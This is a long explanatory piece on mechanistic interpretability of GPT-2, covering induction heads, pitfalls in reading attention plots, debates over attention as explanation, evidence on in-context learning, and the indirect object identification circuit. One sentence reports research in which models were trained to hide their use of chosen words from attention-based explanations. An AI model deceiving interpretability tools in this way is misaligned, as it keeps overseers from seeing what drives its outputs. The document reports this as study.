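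Neither score shows that the model relies on the head. To test this, arena-in-12-weeks has students compare three losses on the second copy: with the model intact, with the candidate head ablated, and with a low-scoring head ablated. The third is a control, because removing almost any head does some damage. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a learner's note, puts the whole exercise at around eight hours for a beginner, most of them spent on ARENA's material.

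### Three stripes, one cell apart

Repeated text produces other stripes too. A duplicate token head attends from a token to an earlier copy of the same token, and the IOI circuit uses heads of this kind. Take the sequence A B C A B C, with a start-of-text token at place 0, and look at the row for the second A, at place 4:

| Head | Attends to | Distance back | With a 50-token block |
|---|---|---|---|
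| Previous token | C, at place 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | B, at place 2 | $n-1$ | 49 |
| Duplicate token | A, at place 1 | $n$ | 50 |

The previous token stripe runs the full length of the plot and stays where it is when the block gets longer. The induction and duplicate token stripes appear only in the second copy, one cell apart, so in a plot of 100 tokens a reader has to check the labels to tell them apart.

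This mistake appears in teaching material. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp* describes the induction head as attending "to the matching token in the first copy", which is what a duplicate token head does. Taken literally, Olsson and colleagues' written recipe for the prefix-matching score averages the attention weight on the tokens just before the earlier copy, $n+1$ places back, instead of just after it. They state the right target elsewhere in the paper, so the error is probably only in the wording, but a student who codes the sentence as written will measure the wrong stripe in the attention pattern.

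It is just as easy to confuse induction heads with duplicate token heads in code. In PyTorch, the induction stripe is the diagonal with offset `1 - n`. A student who writes `-n` ranks heads by duplicate token attention instead, and gets a plausible heatmap with no error message. Mislabeled rows can cause the same confusion. If a student labels each row with the token the model is about to predict, rather than the one it has just read, the row for A gets the label B, and an induction head seems to attend from B to the earlier B.

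Adding a start-of-text token doesn't change the distances between the other tokens, so it only causes errors when code mixes absolute positions from sequences with and without it. Very short repeated blocks can make the induction and previous token stripes coincide. In A B A B, for example, the token after the earlier A is also the token before the current A. Blocks longer than a few tokens avoid this.

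### Mistakes that teachers warn about

An attention head moves whatever the residual stream contains at the position it attends to, and by the later layers much of that may have come from other positions. The TransformerLens notebook calls it an easy mistake to assume that a head attending to " Mary" must be moving information about the word "Mary". In the notebook's example, a full stop may hold a summary of its sentence. A head that attends to the full stop could be moving that summary, and may behave the same way if the sentence ends in a question mark.

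An attention plot shows which positions a head attends to, but not what information is stored there. In the induction circuit, the second A attends to B because a copy of the first A is stored at B's position. A student can test whether a position holds more than its own token by keeping that token fixed and changing the earlier words. If the head's value vector at that position changes, the position also holds information from those words. This is more likely in later layers.

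Students can also misread a head by generalising from one prompt. arena-in-12-weeks notes that head 1.4 in the ARENA toy model can look like an induction head on repeated tokens and like a head that attends to the first token on ordinary prose. A student would dismiss the head after plotting only prose, or expect induction everywhere after plotting only repeated tokens. Students can avoid both mistakes by plotting the head on several kinds of text, including a repeated block with the second half shuffled. A real induction stripe should weaken when the repetition is gone.

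### Mistakes that follow from how attention works

The remaining misreadings follow from the formula for a head's output, whether or not anyone has caught a student making them.

A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on "The", the opening word of a passage, from nearly every row may not be responding to that word. Many heads leave spare weight on the first token, as induction heads do when nothing matches. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tested whether the words themselves matter. They had Llama 2 13B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, read a long book while keeping only the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 in view. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 5.40. Replacing the four opening tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, but keeping only the 1,024 most recent tokens raised it above 5,000.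 So the model relied on having tokens at the start to attend to, but it hardly mattered which ones. A student can run a small version of this test by changing the first word and plotting the head again. If the weight stays on the first token, the pattern did not depend on the word "The".

A large weight can also have a small effect. The head's output is a sum of terms $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, and the plot shows only $A_{ij}$. Suppose the first token gets a weight of 0.9 and its vector $W_{OV} x_j$ has length 0.5, while " Mary" gets a weight of 0.1 and its vector has length 20. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.45 and " Mary" one of length 2, although the first token's cell is darker in the plot. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. BERT's heads often give large weights to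 special separator tokens, but the vectors at those tokens were small, so the tokens contributed much less than their weights suggest. Plotting the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight reveals this error. Length is still only a rough guide, since a long vector has no effect if nothing later in the model uses its direction.

An attention pattern also doesn't show whether a head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to. Multiplying a head's $W_{OV}$ by −1 reverses everything the head writes but leaves its attention pattern unchanged on any text. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the negative name movers attend to " Mary" just as the name movers do, but they lower its logit instead of raising it. Computing the direct effect of a head's output at END on the logits of the two names gives the sign.

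### Does attention explain a prediction?

Researchers argued about a broader version of these problems before anyone had described induction heads. Many papers on text classification printed heatmaps of attention weights over a sentence and presented the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this claim in *Attention is not Explanation*, using models that read a text with a recurrent network and then average the network's outputs with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explain the answer, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the answer.

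On most of the datasets in "Attention is not Explanation", attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures and with the effect of deleting each word. It was also often possible, with the rest of the model held fixed, to find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. In the paper's opening example, a negative film review, the original heatmap highlights "waste". The replacement highlights other words, and the prediction stays the same.

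Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their main objection is that a model learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else it learns, so weights that someone searched for separately, one text at a time, are not ones the model would produce. Finding another set of weights that works does not show that the original set played no part. They also found that on some of the datasets, a model with uniform weights did about as well as one with trained attention, so attention had little to explain there. They then gave trained weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. It generally did better with those weights than with uniform ones, which suggests that trained weights carry information about which words matter.

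I think both papers support narrower claims than their titles make. Jain and Wallace show that a heatmap alone does not identify the words a prediction depended on. One likely reason is that a recurrent network has already mixed each word with its neighbours, so weight on a full stop or a dull word can still carry the sentiment of the whole phrase. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that this doesn't make the weights meaningless.

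Later work mostly supports caution. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted attention weights in order of size and recorded when the model's decision changed. Large weights were only a noisy guide to what mattered, and deleting weights in an order based on gradients often changed the decision with fewer deletions. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give very little weight to chosen words, such as gendered pronouns, while still using them to make predictions.

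Claims about induction heads are usually more modest than the ones in this dispute. Reading the attention weight is enough to establish that head 5.5 takes most of its input from a certain position. Whether this causes the prediction is a separate question, and testing it requires an intervention such as activation patching.

Researchers can also alter the attention pattern directly. Jain and Wallace substituted weights unlike the originals and checked whether the output changed. In another comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, describes the reverse experiment on two-layer attention-only models. The Redwood researchers replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version of what the plot seems to show, then measured how much of the loss from ablating the head this recovered. For the previous token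 head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Adding a rule for matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter or so of the head's effect comes from parts of its pattern that these rules don't describe.

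## How much of in-context learning induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers, but they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. In-context learning is a language model's ability to use what is in its prompt without any change to its weights. Students often finish the induction exercise believing that induction heads are the source of this ability, a belief that goes back to Olsson and colleagues but is stronger than what they proposed. They also used "in-context learning" in a different sense from many later papers.

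### Falling loss and learning from examples

Models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more text to go on. Olsson and colleagues measure this as the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at place 500 as at place 50 ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$). The paper's formal definition subtracts the loss at place 50 from the loss at place 500, so a student who uses it will get a more negative score for more in-context learning.

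In-context learning more commonly means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples. Given "hot: cold, up: down, tall:", the model should answer "short", and researchers count how often it gets such prompts right. Olsson and colleagues chose falling loss because it covers everything a model picks up from a text and does not depend on a choice of tasks. They acknowledged that this measure does not isolate any particular behaviour.

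After early training, $\Delta$ is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every token position, but it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens. Large models are far better at few-shot tasks, so $\Delta$ must leave out much of what makes them better at those tasks.

### The six arguments

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads.

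Their first argument is that in-context learning improved at the same time as induction heads appeared. In models with more than one layer, $\Delta$ rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which the paper calls the phase change, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of this. The change in predictions also looked like induction. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at completing "Dursleys" when it had appeared earlier in the text. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

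The researchers list several reasons for caution. Models may first learn to compose layers in this window, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. The larger models had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots, so their timing is approximate. A constant $\Delta$ doesn't imply a constant mechanism, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, and a further improvement of 0.4 nats from a lower starting point may need a new mechanism.

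The second argument comes from changing the architecture. With smeared keys, which let a single layer do induction, one-layer models also went through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This shows that making induction easier is enough to cause the jump in small models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that, in a related test, suppressing the formation of induction heads during training reduced how much the loss improved over the course of a text, and strengthening their formation increased it.

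The third argument, ablation, is the strongest for the models it covers. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of $\Delta$. Removing most other heads increased it, which shows a weakness of the measure. If an ablation raises the loss at token 50 from 3.4 to 3.8 and the loss at token 500 from 3.0 to 3.3, both predictions get worse, but $\Delta$ rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A student who reports $\Delta$ should therefore also report both losses.

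For small models with MLPs, the researchers call the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism, because MLPs and attention layers may produce the effect together. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), for example, zeroing the top induction head of Pythia-70M, a small open model, lowered a score for completing copied text by 1.41, but zeroing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The drop from removing the head, though large, does not show that the head is mainly responsible for the copying. The larger drop from removing the MLP may reflect general damage to the model rather than the loss of a copying mechanism.

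The other three arguments extend the case to large models, where the researchers ran no ablations. First, they found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that pass the induction test on random tokens and do something more abstract. One helps translate between English, French and German. For a line such as "January bird", another gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, such as "April fish". Second, they argue that a head which finds earlier matches and copies what came next must help whenever text repeats. Third, small and large models look alike in all the researchers' measurements, so the simplest guess is that they work alike.

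*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit with moderate attention scores can blend evidence from longer and shorter matches. Older language models, which counted short word sequences, did much the same to handle sequences they had rarely seen. Such blending is a reason to expect induction heads to lower the loss on ordinary text, where long exact repeats are rare.

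Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The popular version of the claim takes the lower left cell and applies it to the lower right one.

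### Why the heads appear suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters for the model to label. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model can find the answer only in the context. For a long stretch of training, it picked one of the two labels in the context at random and was right half the time. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

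To find out why the change was abrupt, the researchers held parts of the circuit in their finished state from the start of training, a method they call clamping. When only the copying step was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly. They concluded that the change was abrupt because three parts of the circuit depend on one another: the previous token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output.

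A simplified version of their toy model, with one number for each part, shows how this produces a plateau. Let the parts have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is 0.9. Each part learns slowly until the others are in place, and then they all speed up together.

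The jump comes later when either part is harder. More kinds of character delayed the matching step, and more labels delayed the copying step. Muşat and colleagues similarly reduce the circuit to three numbers and derive that, under idealised training, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long.

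These results show that the formation of induction heads can cause a sudden jump on its own. But the experimenters chose tasks that require a lookup, so we can't infer from the results what share of the jump in a language model comes from induction. The same reasoning about interdependent parts applies to other mechanisms built from several heads, so several of them may form at once.

Singh and colleagues also found that ablating one head at a time can understate how much a model depends on induction as a whole. Several of the eight second-layer heads had learned induction. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and keeping only that head gave about 98% accuracy.

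### Ablating heads on few-shot tasks

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested the popular claim more directly. When they ablated the top induction heads in large language models, few-shot performance fell on both abstract pattern recognition and standard language tasks. It fell as much or more when they left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would produce. They concluded that induction heads are essential to few-shot learning.

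Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as "give the opposite", that a few heads write into the residual stream. On the prompt "hot: cold, up: down, tall:", literal induction helps little. It can match the final colon to the earlier ones and copy "cold" or "down", which are the right kind of word but the wrong answers.

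To find the heads that carry function vectors, Yin and Steinhardt average each head's output over correct prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and replace the head's output with its average as the model runs on the shuffled prompt. They score the head by how much this raises the model's score for the right answer. They take the top 2% of heads on this measure and the top 2% on the usual induction score, which in GPT-2 small would be about three heads each.

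Seven of their 12 models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the groups overlapped by 5–15%. The two scores are still related, since function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Simply ablating induction heads is therefore likely to remove some heads that also carry function vectors. To separate the two, the researchers ablated the heads that ranked highest on one score, except those in the top 2% on the other, by replacing their outputs with averages. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt, and $\Delta$ on 10,000 ordinary texts.

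In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

In the larger models, removing induction heads changed $\Delta$ more than removing function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt call this the opposite pattern and believe the choice of measure explains most of the conflict with earlier work. "Opposite" is a little strong, since the gap narrowed as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, including GPT-2 small, removing either kind of head changed $\Delta$ no more than removing random heads did.

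Yin and Steinhardt's comparison is biased toward function-vector heads. They chose these heads for their effect on few-shot prompts but chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens, so one would expect function-vector heads to matter more on few-shot prompts. Scoring and testing the heads on separate tasks reduces this bias but does not remove it. The comparison also leaves intact any head that belongs to both groups, so the effect of those heads is not counted for either group. The finding is best read as evidence that large models can do few-shot tasks without the heads that do only induction.

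This also suggests how to read Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment. In a few-shot prompt, the tokens after earlier separators are the answers to the examples. A function-vector head presumably has to read those answers to work out the task, so blocking attention to them could disable both mechanisms. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating the top induction heads of a speech model completely removed its ability to learn text-to-speech from examples. The same doubt applies to this result, because ranking heads by induction score can pick up heads that do both.

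*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the separated ablations on models that gain layers during training and models that apply the same layers several times. In both kinds of model, and in an ordinary one, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. But the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, on both measures, so the relative importance of the two types of head depends on architecture as well as size.

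Induction may also matter for few-shot learning earlier in training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads form at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads formed. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had high induction scores first, but no heads changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps function-vector heads form, but they did not test whether those heads would still form without it.

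### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The translation head in Olsson and colleagues' large model scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, while a head that copies literally scored 0.89 for copying. Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that models have two kinds of induction head working in parallel: token induction heads, which copy text one token at a time, and concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, even if it spans several tokens. If a tokenizer splits "waterfall" into "water" and "fall", a token induction head copies the two pieces in turn, while a concept induction head copies the word's meaning, which the model can then express in French as "cascade".

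When Feucht and colleagues removed the token induction heads, models could no longer copy sequences verbatim. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, in which people may read a word aloud as another with a related meaning. Concept induction heads matter for translation and looser kinds of copying. The score that students compute on repeated random tokens is suited to finding token induction heads, because random tokens do not form words with meanings to copy. A head with a low score may still do concept induction.

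Token-level induction seems to matter most when a task depends on exact order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing heads with high induction scores hurt the recall of lists in order more than removing random heads did.

### What a student can claim after the exercise

If ablating the induction heads in the exercise worsens predictions on repeated text much more than the control ablation does, a student can say that the model relies on those heads to continue repeated sequences.

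The claim that induction heads cause most of the fall in loss from earlier to later tokens in ordinary text needs further evidence. Olsson and colleagues provide it for small attention-only models like the ARENA one, but Yin and Steinhardt's results don't support the claim for GPT-2 small. A student can test it by computing $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ on ordinary text before and after ablating the induction heads as a group, then comparing the change with the effect of ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers.

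The exercise provides no evidence about few-shot learning because a block of random tokens contains no task to infer. According to published work, induction heads may help few-shot learning develop, but in larger models function-vector heads appear to matter more for it.

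## The indirect object identification circuit, head by head

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 generated sentences and found that it gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of them. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher, which corresponds to about 35 times the probability. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because other words, such as " the" or " his", can also follow "gave a drink to".

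A person could make this choice in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads implements this algorithm. They worked backwards from the logits, searching at each stage for earlier heads that fed the ones they had just found. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on an ABC prompt, but only along chosen routes. The table lists the heads in the order that information flows through them. Brackets mark heads that the researchers call "fuzzy" because their attention is less clear-cut.

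| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0 (0.10) | S2 | S1 | that the name is repeated, and where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 (5.8, 5.9) | S2 | S1+1 | the same |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | a signal to avoid S1 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | a higher logit for IO |
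| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | a lower logit for IO |

These are 18 heads. Another eight, the backup name movers, take over when the name movers are ablated, which brings the total to 26.

Students will also see the circuit described as having 28 heads. Wang and colleagues give that number, in the same wording, in the abstract on the ICLR conference's website and in their 2022 NeurIPS workshop abstract. It is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the paper's own list of heads adds up to 26. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, count 18 heads in six groups, which matches the table without the backup heads.

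### Detecting the repeated name

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend from " went" (position S1+1) to the first " John" and copy its identity to " went". When Wang and colleagues searched for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at S1+1, these two had the largest effects. On random tokens, they also had the highest previous-token scores of all 144 heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which tests every pair of GPT-2's heads for each kind of composition, ranks 4.11 as the strongest source of K-composition for all five of the model's induction heads.

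Wang and colleagues also looked for heads that feed the induction heads' queries at S2, which pointer arithmetic would require, but found no significant effect. The induction in this circuit therefore appears to work through keys.

At the second " John", two groups of heads respond to the repetition. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend directly to S1. This doesn't depend on the output of an earlier head, so even a layer 0 head can do it. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 both rank among the top three for attending to earlier copies in repeated random text. The fuzzy head 0.10 fails that test. On ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence.

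Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to " went" instead. On repeated random tokens, both are among the 20 heads that contribute most to predicting the next token. Head 5.1 also has a high induction score on such text but is not in the circuit. A likely reason is that it needs a longer match than IOI sentences provide. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues varied how many tokens in a row matched the earlier text. With one matching token, 5.5 already had an induction score of about 0.7, while 5.1 scored below 0.3 and rose above 0.7 only for longer matches. In all 15 IOI templates, the token before S1 differs from the token before S2, so the match is always one token long.

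The circuit uses the output of these heads as a pointer, stored at S2, to the position of S1. In their normal role, the heads would predict " went" after the second " John", which would not help the model choose a name four tokens later.

To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with their outputs on sentences where S1 was in the other name's position. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. When the replacement sentences repeated a different name in the same position, the fall was less than 8% as large. So these heads mainly pass on where the repeated name was, rather than which name it was. It is less clear how they encode the position. Wang and colleagues did not check in the weights that the duplicate token heads copy position vectors, or work out how an induction head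 comes to produce a pointer.

Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are weaker versions of the induction heads. Apart from the start of the text, 5.8 attends most to S1+1, but with a weight below 0.1. Head 5.9 also attends to tokens before S1. Both influence the S-inhibition heads' keys, and Wang and colleagues guess that they amplify the position information from the other heads.

### From S2 to the end of the sentence

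The four S-inhibition heads move the information at S2 to END, attending from END to S2 with an average weight of 0.51. They do not need to attend to S1, because the residual vector at S2 already contains the pointer. Path patching shows that the earlier heads affect the S-inhibition heads mainly through their values, which is called V-composition.

The four S-inhibition heads in turn affect the name movers' queries, which is Q-composition. When Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' contribution to those queries with the corresponding output from ABC prompts, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. The S-inhibition heads are named for this result, since they normally reduce attention to the subject.

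The information that John is repeated can only enter the name movers' comparison through the query at END. GPT-2 computes the keys at IO and S1 from the text up to each position, before the second " John" appears, so neither key can carry that information. *Week 8*, a Northeastern University course page on circuits, describes this step as K-composition, with earlier heads modifying keys so that the name movers can find the right name, but that cannot be how the circuit separates IO from S1.

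### The token signal and the position signal

The S-inhibition heads could reduce the name movers' attention to S1 through two signals, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal and the position signal. The token signal would identify the repeated name, so that the name movers attend less to " John" wherever it occurs. The position signal would identify where S1 is, so that the name movers attend less to that position whichever name is there.

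In an ordinary IOI sentence the two signals always agree. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on the original sentence but took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from a different one, chosen to change one signal or both. For the Mary and John sentence, the replacement sentences would look like this, with the average logit difference over the dataset in the last column:

| Sentence supplying the S-inhibition outputs | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
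|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | original | original | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | inverted | original | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | original | inverted | −0.99 |
| When Bob and Alice …, Bob gave | unrelated | inverted | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

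The position signal has more effect than the token signal when the two conflict. If the token signal points to the wrong name but the position signal is intact, the model still scores " Mary" higher than " John", by 1.77. If only the position signal is inverted, the model scores " John" higher, by 0.99.

Wang and colleagues summarise the six results with a sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

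Here $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports a mean error of 7% of the baseline. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average, and adding that constant to the formula cuts the error to about 3%. The constant may reflect a preference for the right name that does not pass through the S-inhibition heads. Within the circuit, the two signals can fully account for the average difference between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1.

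The experiment does not show how the model represents a position. Adding a longer opening to the replacement sentences moved every name but hardly changed the logit difference (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal is not the name's absolute position. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to be mostly the distance between S1 and S2. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes it as a signal to avoid the first or the second name, depending on which one is repeated.

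Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a layer's output into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. In layer 5, removing any one of three directions noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three seemed to respond to a repeated token whose earlier occurrence was next to "and". This suggested that the signal encodes whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

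They then tested the idea without the autoencoders, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from other sentences. These sentences had different names and extra text at the start and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When the only change in the replacement sentences was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

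That result rules out the distance between S1 and S2 as the main signal, as well as a count of names that ignores the word between them. Other cues could account for the remaining 43%. The induction heads' attention suggests how "and" could contribute. If the repeated name came first, S1+1 is " and", and if it came second, S1+1 is a word such as " went". An induction head therefore attends to a different token in each case, so its output can differ.

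### Copying the name that is left

The name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 have the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference. Their average attention weight on IO is 0.59. An attention pattern doesn't show what a head writes, so Wang and colleagues ran two further tests.

The copy score tests the OV circuit on its own. The researchers took the residual vector at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$, and applied the final layer normalisation and the unembedding. The result is the set of logits the head would produce if it attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name is among the top five of the 50,257 tokens. All three name movers score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%.

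This calculation feeds the head an early version of the residual vector, whereas a head in layer 9 or 10 receives one that many layers have added to. The correlation test uses real forward passes. For each sentence and each name $N$, the researchers compared the head's attention to the name with

$$\langle h_i(X),\, W_U[N] \rangle$$

the dot product of the head's output on sentence $X$ with the name's unembedding vector, which measures how strongly the head pushes that name's logit up. For the subject they added the attention to S1 and S2 together. Over 500 samples the correlation was above 0.81, so the more a name mover attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit. The dot product leaves out the final layer normalisation, but approximations that included it gave similar correlations.

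Together the tests make a good case that name movers copy whatever name they attend to and are not specialised in indirect objects. Inverting both of the S-inhibition heads' signals makes the name movers attend to " John" at S1 and copy that instead.

### Two heads that lower the right answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to IO, but path patching their direct effect on the logits increases the logit difference, so they normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name. To test whether these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, Wang and colleagues computed their copy score with the sign of $W_{OV}$ reversed. The score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. With all heads outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference is about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's, and ablating these two heads as well raises it to 4.07.

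Some heads make correct predictions less confident. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, because a confident wrong prediction greatly increases the loss. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) supported this idea in *Copy Suppression* by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict a second "love", and suppressing it leaves more probability for "war".

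In the IOI sentence, the name movers predict " Mary", which has already occurred, so it meets the same conditions. Suppression is unhelpful here because copying gives the right answer.

To measure how much of head 10.7's behavior this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered the attended token's logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. They report that the head makes the model better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities more closely match how often it is right. That is close to what Wang and colleagues meant by hedging, but McDougall and colleagues do not know why training produces such heads. Their detailed weight analysis covers only 10.7.

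### Missing parts

Wang and colleagues traced only attention heads and left the MLPs running normally. In their checks on the MLPs, removing the first one reversed the model's preference between the names, while removing any one of the other 11 had little effect. Removing all 11 together gave a logit difference of −1.1. The later MLPs therefore matter jointly, but these experiments don't show what they contribute. McDougall and colleagues, plausibly, treat the first MLP's output as the model's effective token embedding, so removing it would disrupt almost everything downstream. GPT-Neo, a model of similar size, may use its MLPs more directly. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda relays a comment by Arthur Conmy, one of the IOI researchers, that GPT-Neo does the task by composing MLPs.

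Wang and colleagues did not intervene on layer normalisation either, so its effect is also missing from the explanation.

The paper also does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. The pointer must already be at S2, but a head at END still has to select that position. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) partly explains this for head 8.6. It splits GPT-2 small's weight matrices into simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Components of duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 feed a key component of 8.6, so the repetition information at S2 seems to help 8.6 find that position as well as supplying what it passes on. Deleting this key component and its matching query component from the weights strongly reduced 8.6's attention to S2.

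The same method only partly explained how head 5.5 picks the right token. Cao and colleagues found a key component that responds to tokens following a name, but none specific to the token after " John". In the example sentence, " and" also follows a name, so that component alone does not explain why 5.5 attends to " went".

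## Activation patching: the metric, the corrupted prompt and the three runs

Much of the evidence for what each head does in the IOI circuit comes from replacing a value inside the model and measuring how the prediction changes. In the basic version, activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and overwrites one internal value with its value from another prompt. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes it as the main causal technique. The code takes only a few lines. Choosing how to score the prediction and which second prompt to use is harder, and both choices affect which heads appear to matter.

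### Why exercises use the logit difference

For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the score is

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{" Mary"}) - \text{logit}(\text{" John"})$$

with both logits read at END. A positive score means that the model prefers the right name.

Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes everything that affects both names equally. Suppose a head raises the logit of every name by the same amount because the sentence calls for a person. This raises the probability of " Mary" but doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John, and the logit difference stays the same.

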